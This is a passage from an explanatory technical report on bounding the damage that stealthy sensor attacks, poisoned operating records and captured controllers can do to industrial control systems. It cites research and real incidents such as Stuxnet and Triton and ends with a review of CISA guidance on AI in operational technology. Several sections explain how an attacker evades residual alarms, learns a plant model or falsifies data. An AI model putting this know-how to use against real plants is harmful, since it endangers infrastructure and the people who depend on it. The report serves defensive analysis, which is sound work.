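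The attacker has replaced the tank's readings with their own, so the controller no longer corrects the real level. Only the tank's own tendency to settle, described by k, limits the damage. The table gives the worst deviation in centimetres for the linear controller, a captured controller whose valve can deliver 0.4, and a captured controller behind the safety filter that tests the estimate. That filter was designed to keep the level within 1.5 cm.

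| True k | Linear controller, no alarm | Captured controller | Captured controller behind filter, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 4 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 1.00 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

An error of about 5% in one coefficient doubles every figure. The two-neuron network's worst case rises from 0.81 to 1.62 cm, so the network is no more robust to this error than the linear rule. Widening the safety margin wouldn't fix the filter, because at k = 0.95 even a filter that forced the predicted level to zero at every step would let the tank reach 1.8 cm.

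The defender may never notice the model error in normal operation. If the tank starts 1 cm off its set point with a correct estimate and k is 0.95, the wrong model adds about 0.05 to the residual, which is one standard deviation of the sensor noise assumed earlier. Even at k = 1, the controller brings the level back smoothly as long as the readings are genuine.

*Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (Umsonst, 2019) derives the general version for linear plants. Under the worst sensor attack, the estimation error follows the plant's own dynamics, without the estimator's corrections, which is why the damage to the unstable tank had no limit.

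### Bounds for a whole set of models

The safest remedy is to prove the bound for every model that might be true. If the tank overflows at 1.5 cm, the linear controller is safe for every k up to 0.946. The defender only needs to know that k is no higher than that.

With several uncertain coefficients, the defender can look for one function V = zᵀPz that satisfies the earlier inequalities for all models at once. For a fixed P, the next value of V is a convex function of the plant's coefficients, so if the coefficients lie in a box, the defender only has to check the box's corners, though twenty uncertain coefficients give about a million of them. Using the same P for every model may loosen the bound, but the proof then also covers a plant whose coefficients drift within the box as equipment wears or fouls.

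The result depends on the worst model in the set, however unlikely that model is. If the set includes k = 1, the bound is infinite.

### Averages and tails

A defender who finds the worst model too pessimistic can assign probabilities to the models and summarise the resulting damage figures with a risk measure. Anand and colleagues list five such measures. Suppose k is equally likely to be any of the ten values 0.86, 0.87, ..., 0.95.

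| Risk measure | Meaning | Deviation, cm |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal loss | figure for the standard model, k = 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Expected loss | average over all models | 0.93 |
| Value-at-risk, 80% | smallest figure that at least 80% of models do not exceed | 1.14 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | average over the worst 20% of models | 1.47 |
| Worst case | figure for the worst model | 1.60 |

The average of the ten coefficients is 0.905, which on its own would give a deviation of 0.84. The expected loss is higher because a tank that settles more slowly than expected increases the damage by more than settling faster by the same amount would reduce it.

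This asymmetry can make an average useless. If k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the expected loss is infinite, because models with k close to 1 contribute so much. But the average over any finite sample of models is finite, so a defender who estimated the expected loss by sampling would get a falsely reassuring number. The 90% value-at-risk is finite, at 4 cm, but it doesn't measure the loss in the remaining 10% of models.

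When the set of models is continuous, sampling is often the only practical way to compute these measures. The simplest guarantee uses the largest value in the sample. If the defender draws 459 models at random and computes the worst-case damage for each, then with 99% confidence at most 1% of all models have a worst-case damage above the largest one found. This guarantee doesn't limit the damage in that last 1%, and it assumes that the defender drew the models from the right distribution, which is hard to check when there is only one real plant.

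Sampled guarantees can also cover whether an attack stays hidden, rather than how much damage it does. In *Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems*, Anand, Teixeira and Ahlén (2021) study an attacker who knows the plant only within limits and wants a single attack that stays hidden on every model within them. They maximise the average damage energy over a sample of these models, using a matrix condition like the one for the output-to-output gain but covering all the sampled models together. In their example, the attacker controls the actuator of a hydroelectric generator whose turbine has an uncertain time constant between 4 and 6.

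| Models sampled | Average damage energy | Share of models on which the attack might not stay hidden | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 638 | 71% | 17 s |
| 15 | 629 | 51% | 116 s |
| 21 | 617 | 41% | 578 s |

The third column gives the guarantee, which holds with 99% confidence. It covers only whether the attack stays hidden and does not limit the damage on models outside the sample. It is also weak, since even with 21 models the attack might be visible on two fifths of the possible plants. By the paper's formula, lowering that share to 10% would take about 140 models. If computing time kept growing as it does in the table, running that many would take a week or more for a plant with three states.

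### Who knows the plant?

The attacker in that study knows less than the operator. Anand and colleagues point out that either side may be uncertain about the plant, which gives four cases.

| Operator knows the plant | Attacker knows the plant | What the damage figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the worst hidden attack on the one true plant |
| no | yes | a risk measure over the worst-case figures of all possible plants |
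| yes | no | the most damaging single attack that stays hidden on every possible plant |
| no | no | the single attack that scores highest on a risk measure, with some traces passing as model error |

Most of the literature assumes that both the operator and the attacker know the plant, which the review calls far from reality. The review calls it realistic to assume that neither knows the plant, and optimistic to assume that only the operator does.

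Learning the true plant model gives the operator a correct worst-case figure but doesn't necessarily make the plant safer. Suppose the tank's operator discovers that k is 0.95 and corrects the estimator. The worst case rises from 1.6 to 1.78 cm, because the corrected estimator allows the attacker to provoke slightly larger commands. The new knowledge makes the plant safer only if the operator uses it to redesign the controller or tighten the alarm.

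An operator with an imperfect plant model also has to tolerate larger residuals. If model error can add 0.05 to the tank's residual in normal service, the threshold has to rise from 0.2 to 0.25 to keep false alarms as rare as before. The worst damage an undetected attack can do then rises by a quarter, to 2 cm at k = 0.95. The operator may mistake an attack for ordinary model error even if it would have been obvious with a perfect model.

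The attacker's ignorance lowers the figure, for the same reason that moving first is a disadvantage in a game. If P is the plant, then

maxₐ E[J(P, a)] ≤ E[maxₐ J(P, a)].

The left side applies to an attacker who must choose one attack for all plants, and the right side to one who sees the plant first. Suppose two plants are equally likely, and each has an attack that does 10 units of damage to it but immediately triggers the alarm on the other. An attacker who knows which plant it is always does 10 units of damage, while one who doesn't know averages 5.

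The sensor attack on the tank shows why a defender shouldn't count on this reduction. The attacker only has to send the reading x̂ + r, where r is the residual they want. Computing x̂ requires the estimator's coefficients and the controller's rule, but not the tank's true k. An attacker can therefore carry out the worst sensor attack on the tank without ever having studied it.

### Models learned from records

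A defender without reliable equations can build the set of possible models from operating records. Suppose a disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05 cm acts on the tank at every step, and the defender knows what the valve does but not k. In one record the valve is neutral and the level goes from 1 cm to 0.92 cm. Allowing for the disturbance, k is between 0.87 and 0.97. In another record the level goes from 1 cm to 0.87 cm, so k is between 0.82 and 0.92. Only values from 0.87 to 0.92 fit both records.

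For a linear plant with many states, the records satisfy

X₊ = AX₋ + BU + W,

where X₋ holds the recorded states, U the commands, X₊ the states one step later and W the unknown disturbances. Every permitted W gives a possible pair of matrices A and B. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) describes the usual way to enclose these pairs in a matrix zonotope, which is a central matrix plus a sum of fixed matrices with weights between −1 and 1. To find the reachable set, a program multiplies the set of models by the current set of states, adds the disturbance and repeats. The program uses the whole set of models at each step, so it in effect allows the plant to be a different model every time.

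A plain matrix zonotope includes more models than the records justify. For the tank, it averages the two records and gives k between 0.845 and 0.945, because it allows combinations of disturbances under which the two records would need different values of k. A constrained matrix zonotope requires a single model to fit all the records, and for the tank it recovers the exact range. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory* (2026) analyses how this constraint tightens the reachable sets and notes that the method takes considerably more computing time.

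With the disturbance included, the worst undetected deviation under the linear controller is (0.08 + 0.05)/(1 − k).

| What the defender uses | Range for k | Worst undetected deviation, cm |
|---|---|---|
| First record only | 0.87 to 0.97 | 4.3 |
| Both records, plain matrix zonotope | 0.845 to 0.945 | 2.4 |
| Both records, constrained matrix zonotope | 0.87 to 0.92 | 1.6 |
| Exact knowledge of the tank | 0.90 | 1.3 |

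The same set of models can also support a barrier function, as in *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025). For a tank that overflows at 1.5 cm, two records are nearly enough to prove safety with the barrier function h = 1.5 − |x|. The proof narrowly fails because, with k = 0.92, a tank at 1.5 cm could reach 1.51 cm at the next step.

*Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Multiplication* (2025) states the two assumptions behind this kind of guarantee. One is that the disturbances stay within a known limit. If the defender assumes a limit of 0.026 instead of 0.05, the two records leave only values of k between 0.894 and 0.896. This range looks very precise but excludes the true value, 0.90. A slightly wrong limit is more dangerous than a badly wrong one, because a limit of 0.02 would leave no possible value of k and so reveal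 the mistake.

The other assumption is that the data matrix of X₋ and U has full rank, which means the recorded states and commands varied independently enough. Logs from a well-run plant may not satisfy it. If the controller always issued u = −0.4x, the operator can't tell from the log how much of each change came from the tank and how much from the valve. To find out, the operator has to disturb the plant deliberately, which is a drawback when the plant has to stay near its set point.

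Some methods keep refining the model while the plant runs. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) narrows the set of possible models with each new measurement. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) updates the set for plants that change over time, and its tests include a real-world experiment. Both help against wear and slow drift. But if a sensor attack is already under way, the attacker supplies the new measurements, so the defender may discard the true model and keep one that suits the attacker. A defender who expects sensor attacks should update the model only from readings that the attacker can't alter.

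### Poisoned records

An attacker who reaches the stored records can do more than loosen a bound. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, consider an engineer who runs an experiment on a linear plant, stores the results and computes a controller directly from them. The attacker alters the recorded states so that a plant with matrix A appears to have matrix A + δI, which shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount δ. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which one of the plant's natural patterns grows or shrinks at each step, like k for the tank.)

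Suppose that, under any linear controller, each eigenvalue of the real plant differs from the corresponding eigenvalue of the apparent plant by δ. If δ is at least 2 in size, every linear controller that stabilises the apparent plant makes the real one unstable. A stabilising controller gives the apparent plant eigenvalues smaller than 1 in size, so the real plant's eigenvalues are all larger than 1 in size.

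For the tank, a shift of 2 makes k look like 2.9. A controller u = −Kx stabilises that apparent tank only if K is between 1.9 and 3.9. On the real tank, 0.9 − K is then between −3 and −1, so the level swings back and forth by growing amounts.

The attacker needs the recorded data but not the plant's equations or the engineer's design method. Digge and colleagues say earlier attacks of this kind required both. Their proof assumes that the sensors measure every state, that the experiment's commands varied enough and that the controller is linear. They tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four states, using 15 recorded steps. The design program reported success, but the actual closed loop diverged, both with and without moderate noise added to the data.

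The proof holds for noise-free data and does not cover a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The attack may also be easier to notice than the paper suggests. The paper calls it difficult to detect because the altered record is consistent with some linear plant, but in its simulation the false states moved far from the true ones after a few steps. Without control, a tank with k = 2.9 would turn a 1 cm deviation into 420 metres after ten steps. A shift in the other direction, to k = −1.1, would make the level jump across its set point at every step. An engineer who knows that a tank left alone drifts gradually back would reject either record. The attack is more plausible where nobody understands the plant well and engineers therefore rely on data.

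A shift of 2 is also the smallest that defeats every stabilising linear controller. If the shift is 1, the tank appears to have k = 1.9, and controllers with K between 0.9 and 1.9 work on both the apparent and the real tank. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who targets only the least stable part of a plant might succeed with much smaller changes.

A much smaller shift is enough to corrupt a damage figure. If the true k is 0.95, shifting the estimate by −0.05 makes the tank look like the standard one, with k = 0.9. That value would pass any plausibility check, and the defender would certify a worst case of 0.8 cm when the true one is 1.6 cm. Anyone who relies on a bound computed from data therefore has to protect the records as carefully as the controller.

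### How long the attacker has to watch

Attackers can also build models from data. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who at first only observes a plant's states and commands. The attacker then mounts a covert attack, using a simulated plant based on those observations to generate false readings. The operator knows the true plant and checks whether the variance of the residual is normal.

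For a plant with one state, the probability that an attacker who has watched for L steps escapes a long-running test is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

Here δ is the variance error that the alarm tolerates (unrelated to the shift in the poisoned records), and 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings. With δβ = 0.1, 63 steps are enough for a 90% chance of escape and 112 for a 99% chance. On a plant that updates once a second, these take about one and two minutes.

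Making the alarm ten times stricter raises the 63 steps to 603, or about ten minutes. But the operator then has to test over a window about a hundred times as long to keep the same guarantee on false alarms, so the change burdens the operator more than the attacker.

Khojasteh and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the attacker's chance of escape that covers every learning method, but it is too loose to reassure the defender much. In their example, the unknown coefficient lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and δβ is 0.11. Even for an attacker who has observed nothing, the bound allows a 69% chance of escape, whereas guessing the middle of the range would succeed 37% of the time.

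In simulations, an attacker who learned for eight steps escaped detection more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording. Adding random variations to the commands reduced the attacker's success but worsened control performance. Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong variations can also help an attacker using some learning methods, because larger movements provide more information about the plant's dynamics. Secret watermarks in the commands don't help against this attacker, who sees the commands and can include the watermark's effect in the false readings.

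More damaging attacks may need a more accurate model. The covert attack on the tank, for example, assumed an error of only 0.01 in the attacker's coefficient. Suppose the controller halves each deviation per step, and the attacker knows what the valve does and sees the level and the command every second. The attacker can then use ordinary statistics to reduce the typical error to 0.01 after about 7,500 readings, or two hours, however small the disturbances are.

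### The controller's internal state

An attacker may know every equation without knowing the controller's internal state, x̂, which depends on readings from before the intrusion. The attacker needs x̂ to choose the false reading in the worst sensor attack on the tank.

Umsonst asks whether an attacker who knows the full model and can read all the sensors can work it out. For linear plants with ordinary random noise, the attacker can eventually estimate the state exactly if and only if the controller's own dynamics are not unstable. If they are stable, the attacker's error shrinks exponentially fast. In the tank, the estimator and controller together give

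x̂⁺ = (0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5)x̂ + 0.5y = 0.5y,

so the attacker knows the next estimate after a single reading. If the estimator corrected itself by 0.2 of the residual instead of 0.5, the first coefficient would be 0.3, and after five readings only 0.24% of the attacker's initial error would remain. Umsonst finds that an attacker can also accurately estimate the internal state of an alarm with linear dynamics.

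An unstable controller would keep its state hidden, but it would create other problems. Umsonst proposes adding random noise inside the controller, so that the attacker's estimate of x̂ is never exact, even if the attacker knows the noise's statistics. The noise limits the attack but doesn't prevent it. If the attacker's estimate is off by up to 0.05, the attacker can still avoid the alarm by aiming for a residual of 0.15 instead of 0.2. The average deviation at the end of the attack then falls from 0.8 to about 0.6 cm, but the controller is noisier even when there is no attack.

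The attacker's ignorance of the plant is a poor basis for a certificate, because the defender can't measure what the attacker knows. Design documents may leak, and the operator may keep a copy of the plant model on the network that the attacker has entered. Even without either, according to these results, an attacker needs minutes or hours of observation to learn enough about a simple plant that updates once a second. A guarantee that depends on the attacker's ignorance therefore holds only for a limited time, and a defender who doesn't know when the eavesdropping began can't tell when that time runs out.

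## What do the bounds leave out at a real plant?

A bound covers only the attacks, equipment and damage included in its threat model. Laboratory plants, detailed simulators and past attacks give some idea of how well that model matches a real plant.

### Stealthy attacks on a water plant

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reported attacks on a working, room-sized water-treatment plant. In one stage a pump adds acid to the water. The controller starts the pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it below 6.95. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes, pipes and probes.

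Urbina and colleagues began with simple attacks, such as a false high pH reading and a pump that kept running after a stop command. A CUSUM alarm, which keeps a running total of the residual, caught all of them. They don't accept this as evidence of security, because an attacker who knows the alarm will design an attack that it misses. So they measured how far an undetected attacker could push the plant per minute, and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

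How long the attacker needed to bring the pH below 5 depended on the plant model inside the alarm. It took more than five minutes with the best of the three models and less than three minutes with the other two, but none of them prevented it.

In another stage the attacker tried to overflow a tank by making the level reading rise more slowly than the water. The controller closes the inlet when the reading reaches 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the attacker needs the reading to be 0.3 metres too low. An alarm that judged each reading separately could prevent this only with a threshold so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM alarm prevented a spill with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues call that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank. The estimate also rests on only eight hours of normal running,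 or about three false alarms at that rate.

Pumps and valves set the flows through this tank, so its level does not settle by itself. In the earlier notation k is 1, so the effect of an undetected sensor attack has no limit, and the alarm can only slow it down.

The team also recorded traffic at a large American waterworks with more than 100 controllers. They could measure false alarms but could not attack the plant, so they calculated attacks on the recorded signals. An alarm that predicted each signal partly from a closely related one left the attacker less room to manipulate the signal undetected than an alarm that used only the signal's own past. This result assumes that the attacker controls only one of the two signals.

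### Simulated grids and chemical plants

Lakshminarayana, Yau and Teo (2017), in *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*, falsified the readings from one voltage sensor on a standard nine-node grid in PowerWorld, a simulator that the power industry uses. When the attack alarm sounds, the controller subtracts its estimate of the attack from the reading. The attacker can tolerate an occasional alarm, but must weigh the size of the false value against the chance that the controller removes it. In a one-sensor example, the false value that did the most harm in a single step had a 30% chance of setting off the alarm.

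The attack was computed on a linear model of the grid and then run in the simulator. The controller was supposed to hold one node at 83.5% of its nominal voltage, but after 30 steps under attack the voltage was at 65%. Without an attack, the linear model had matched the simulator closely. The attack maximised the error in the controller's estimate rather than the voltage drop, so a different attack might push the voltage lower.

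The same study includes the harm from false alarms. If the controller's estimate of the attack is poor, every false alarm makes it spoil a genuine reading. When the estimate was poor enough, an alarm that sounded all the time did more harm than the attacks that an alarm with a moderate threshold missed. The best threshold is therefore higher in a plant that reacts automatically than in one where a person checks each alarm.

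Chemical engineers often test ideas on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 11 valves and 41 measurements, modelled on a real one. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, froze one reading at a time at the lowest or highest value it had reached in a run with disturbances but no attack. Of the 32 attacks they list, 24 ended in a safety shutdown. The table gives some of these attacks.

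| Sensor | Frozen at | Result | Time to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | high | reactor pressure too high | 18 minutes |
| Flow of one raw material (feed C) | low | reactor pressure too high | 21 minutes |
| Reactor level | high | too much liquid in the stripping column | 1.2 hours |
| Reactor pressure | low | reactor pressure too high | 8 hours |
| Reactor pressure | high | higher operating costs | none |

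A false temperature reading caused a shutdown in 18 minutes, while freezing the pressure sensor took eight hours to cause one, even though someone worried about excess pressure would naturally protect the pressure sensor first. Timing also mattered. When the attacker froze the pressure reading for two hours and then waited for eight, the controller brought the pressure back to normal within three hours.

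Krotofil and Cárdenas's results did not closely match earlier ones from a simplified model of the same process. They attributed the difference to the full model being much more nonlinear and to a different control scheme. A bound proved on a simplified model could be wrong for the real plant for the same reasons.

Scale is a further difficulty. This simulated plant has 18 controllers working together, whereas each benchmark in the 2026 verification competition had one network. Certifying each controller separately would not be enough, because a false reading in the reactor can overfill a column downstream.

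All three studies used classical controllers, either on-off rules or fixed formulas based on the error and its running sum. The studies show that stealthy sensor attacks work on realistic equipment, but not how much damage the same attacks would do under a learned controller.

### Attacks outside the threat model

Real attackers have broken the assumptions behind many of the bounds. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, by Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, describes Stuxnet, a worm that researchers found on computers in Iran in 2010. It infected the machines that engineers use to program industrial controllers, then inserted its own code into the controllers and overwrote certain process values every five seconds. It also hid this code from any engineer who inspected a controller.

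Stuxnet violated the assumption that the controller's code stays fixed. A certificate for a neural network applies only to particular coefficients, so it no longer holds once other code issues the commands. The bounds for a captured controller still hold only if the attacker can't also rewrite the part that limits the commands. The common assumption that the attacker is well informed looks justified, since Cárdenas and colleagues report that Stuxnet's makers knew every detail of the target's configuration.

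Cárdenas and colleagues argue that such attackers can hide their code but not its physical effect, so the defender should monitor the plant itself. They expected this to work on some plants with negligible false alarms. The tank with a false alarm every three hours is less encouraging. A covert attack would also keep the physical effect out of the sensor readings.

In December 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The bounds assume that the defender knows in advance which channels are exposed, and that assumption failed here. A list of vulnerable sensors and actuators in a feedback loop would probably not have included the operators' screens. The attackers also made no effort to stay hidden, so a bound on stealthy attacks would not have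 applied.

The attacker-defender model fits the Ukrainian case better, because it treats an open breaker as a lost line. But the operator in the model responds as well as the remaining equipment allows. In Ukraine, the intruders had disabled some of the remote-control equipment, so crews had to drive to substations and close breakers by hand.

In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Safety controllers are separate computers that shut a plant down when a pressure or temperature passes its limit. The intruders loaded their own code, but the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely. Safety filters and switches to a backup controller depend on the same kind of trusted component. A bound that relies on such a component can be trusted only as far as the evidence shows that an attacker can't reach it.

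An attack in April 2025 needed far less skill. Intruders used the remote controls of a dam in Bremanger, Norway, to fully open a valve, which released about 500 litres of water a second. Nobody was hurt. The most harmful command was at the limit of the valve's range, so a bound based on actuator limits covers this attack. Studies that consider only stealthy attacks assume that an operator will quickly stop a conspicuous one, but the Bremanger valve stayed open for four hours.

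### What counts as damage

Most of the bounds limit how far the plant strays from its set point, but the harm can be serious even when that distance is small. Urbina and colleagues could not test stealthy attacks on their plant's pumps, because an attacker would have to switch the pumps on and off so rapidly that they would break, even though the water level would hardly move.

The tank with an alarm has the same weakness. Suppose the attacker makes the residual alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 at every step. The alarm stays silent, and the level moves only about 0.014 cm either side of its set point, compared with 0.8 cm in the worst attack. But the valve reverses direction every second, or 86,400 times a day. A defender who measures damage only by the level would miss the wear on the valve until it failed.

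Measuring peak damage rather than lasting damage can change which controller looks safer. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues attacked the actuators that keep the frequency at 60 Hz. A proportional controller, which reacts only to the present error, let the attacker hold the frequency well above 60 Hz indefinitely. A controller that also used the running sum of past errors brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, but the attacker could briefly cause a larger error. The second controller is better if lasting error matters more, but a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can wreck generators, so the brief peak may be worse on this grid.

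A learned controller that receives only the present measurement has no running sum, so it may be unable to remove a persistent error of this kind. A network with memory could learn to do so, though ordinary training does not guarantee it.

Harm also tends to begin suddenly. The membranes in the water plant are safe at a pH of 6 and in danger below 5, but a typical damage measure rises smoothly between the two. The model may also not cover what happens beyond such a limit. The simulated chemical plant shuts down when the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, so Krotofil and Cárdenas measure damage by the time to shutdown, the operating cost and the product quality. If an attacker had disabled the shutdown, as Triton's makers could have done, the reactor might burst, and none of those measures accounts for that.

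Cascades are hard to capture for a similar reason. When the frequency strays too far, protective equipment disconnects parts of a grid, which can overload the rest. A model of one generator's frequency doesn't include these effects.

### What robustness costs

Protecting a plant against the worst case usually makes it run less well on ordinary days. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, quantify this loss for linear plants with known equations and a fully measured state. Their controller minimises the average linear-quadratic objective when the disturbance is partly random noise and partly chosen by an attacker with limited energy. As in H-infinity control, a number γ sets how heavily the attacker's energy use is penalised, and a lower γ gives a more cautious controller.

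To calculate the trade-off for the stable tank, we assume that the controller measures the true level, the attacker pushes the level directly, and the cost at each step is the squared deviation plus the squared command. The everyday cost in the table is the average cost per step under random noise with variance 1.

| Design | Command | Everyday cost | Largest ratio of damage energy to attack energy |
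|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | −0.54x | 1.48 | 3.17 |
| γ² = 4 | −0.65x | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| γ² = 2 | −0.84x | 1.71 | 1.93 |

Reducing the worst ratio by a fifth raises the everyday cost by only about 2%, but reducing it by two fifths raises that cost by 16%.

Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this extra cost. Both bounds shrink with the fourth power of γ. The upper bound is low if the actuators can easily move the plant in every direction, and the lower bound is high if disturbances build up strongly in some direction under the ordinary controller. An engineer can use these properties to judge how robust to make the controller before the extra cost becomes too high.

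Learned controllers follow no such neat rule. In the robot tests described earlier, robust training sometimes lowered normal performance and sometimes raised it.

If the true worst case is safe but the bound is too loose to prove it, the defender may restrict a valve or retrain a network unnecessarily. But often the defender only needs to know whether the plant can cross a particular limit, and a loose bound can be enough for that. For the two-neuron network, the looser and tighter certificates give bounds of 0.88 and 0.81 cm. Both prove, under their assumptions, that a tank with a 1.5 cm limit will not overflow, so the tighter bound has no practical advantage there.

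### Worst case or likelihood?

Many security managers object to worst-case figures because they have a limited budget and rank threats by likelihood as well as damage. A worst-case analysis may give the same infinite figure to an attack that any intruder could carry out and to one that needs years of preparation.

A bound may also assume an attacker who could not exist. In the grid simulation by Urbina and colleagues, the attacker knows exactly how much electricity consumers will use at the next moment, which even the controller doesn't know. They expect a real attacker to be more cautious, and so to do less damage.

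The likelihoods of attacks are hard to estimate. Cárdenas and colleagues wrote in 2011 that few cyberattacks on control systems had been confirmed in decades of use. An estimate based on that record would have given an attack like Stuxnet almost no probability before it appeared. Alderson, Brown and colleagues also objected that attackers adapt to the defences.

Within its threat model, a worst-case bound doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If better tools, including AI systems, allow less skilled intruders to plan stealthy attacks, the defender has to revise the likelihood of an attack but not the bound. But skill does affect which threat model is the right one. A bound that assumes one falsified sensor doesn't cover an intruder with the abilities of Stuxnet's makers, who can replace the controller.

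Likelihood is therefore most useful for choosing which threat models to analyse first. Once the defender has chosen one, a low estimated probability is a weak reason to ignore a worst case such as a burst reactor or a wrecked generator. Nobody has enough data to check the estimate, and the harm can't be undone.

### Official guidance

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) for owners of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The document advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to ensure every process using AI can fall back on conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that large language models "almost certainly should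 not be used to make safety decisions".

Human approval is practical for a slow process such as the butadiene column in Yokkaichi, but impossible for a fast one such as plasma control. A person may also approve a harmful command if they see the same false readings as the controller, as in the worst attack on the tank with an alarm. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors and their own senses. The separate sensors help only if the attacker hasn't falsified them too.

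Switching to conventional automation protects the plant from a faulty or compromised neural network, but does little against false sensor readings. In the tank example, the two-neuron network and the linear rule it replaced allow almost the same worst-case damage under a stealthy sensor attack. The defender therefore needs a bound for the fallback controller as well. Operators can also fall back on manual control, as the Ukrainian distributors did to restore power, but CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually.

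The guidance includes a fictional example of an owner deciding whether to use AI to predict generator failures. The owner sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and caps network bandwidth use at 80%. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. The example sets no limit on the damage an attacker could do through the system. Its AI predicts failures but controls nothing, so the example is a poor guide to what an owner should require of a learned controller.

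Earlier standards concentrated on keeping attackers out. Cárdenas and colleagues reviewed the American rules and guidelines of 2011, including those for electric utilities and industrial automation, and found that these aimed to raise awareness, help operators write security policies and recommend basic protections. In their view, these efforts had not explored the new research problems that arise once a control system is under attack, when a bound on damage would be useful.

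CISA also tells owners to update and validate their AI models regularly. This is sensible where a process changes over time, but a certificate for a neural network covers only the version the verifier checked. Every retraining therefore requires a new proof, which can take hours even for a small controller. An owner who can't get a new proof after each update would do better with a bound that holds for any controller, such as a limit on the valve.
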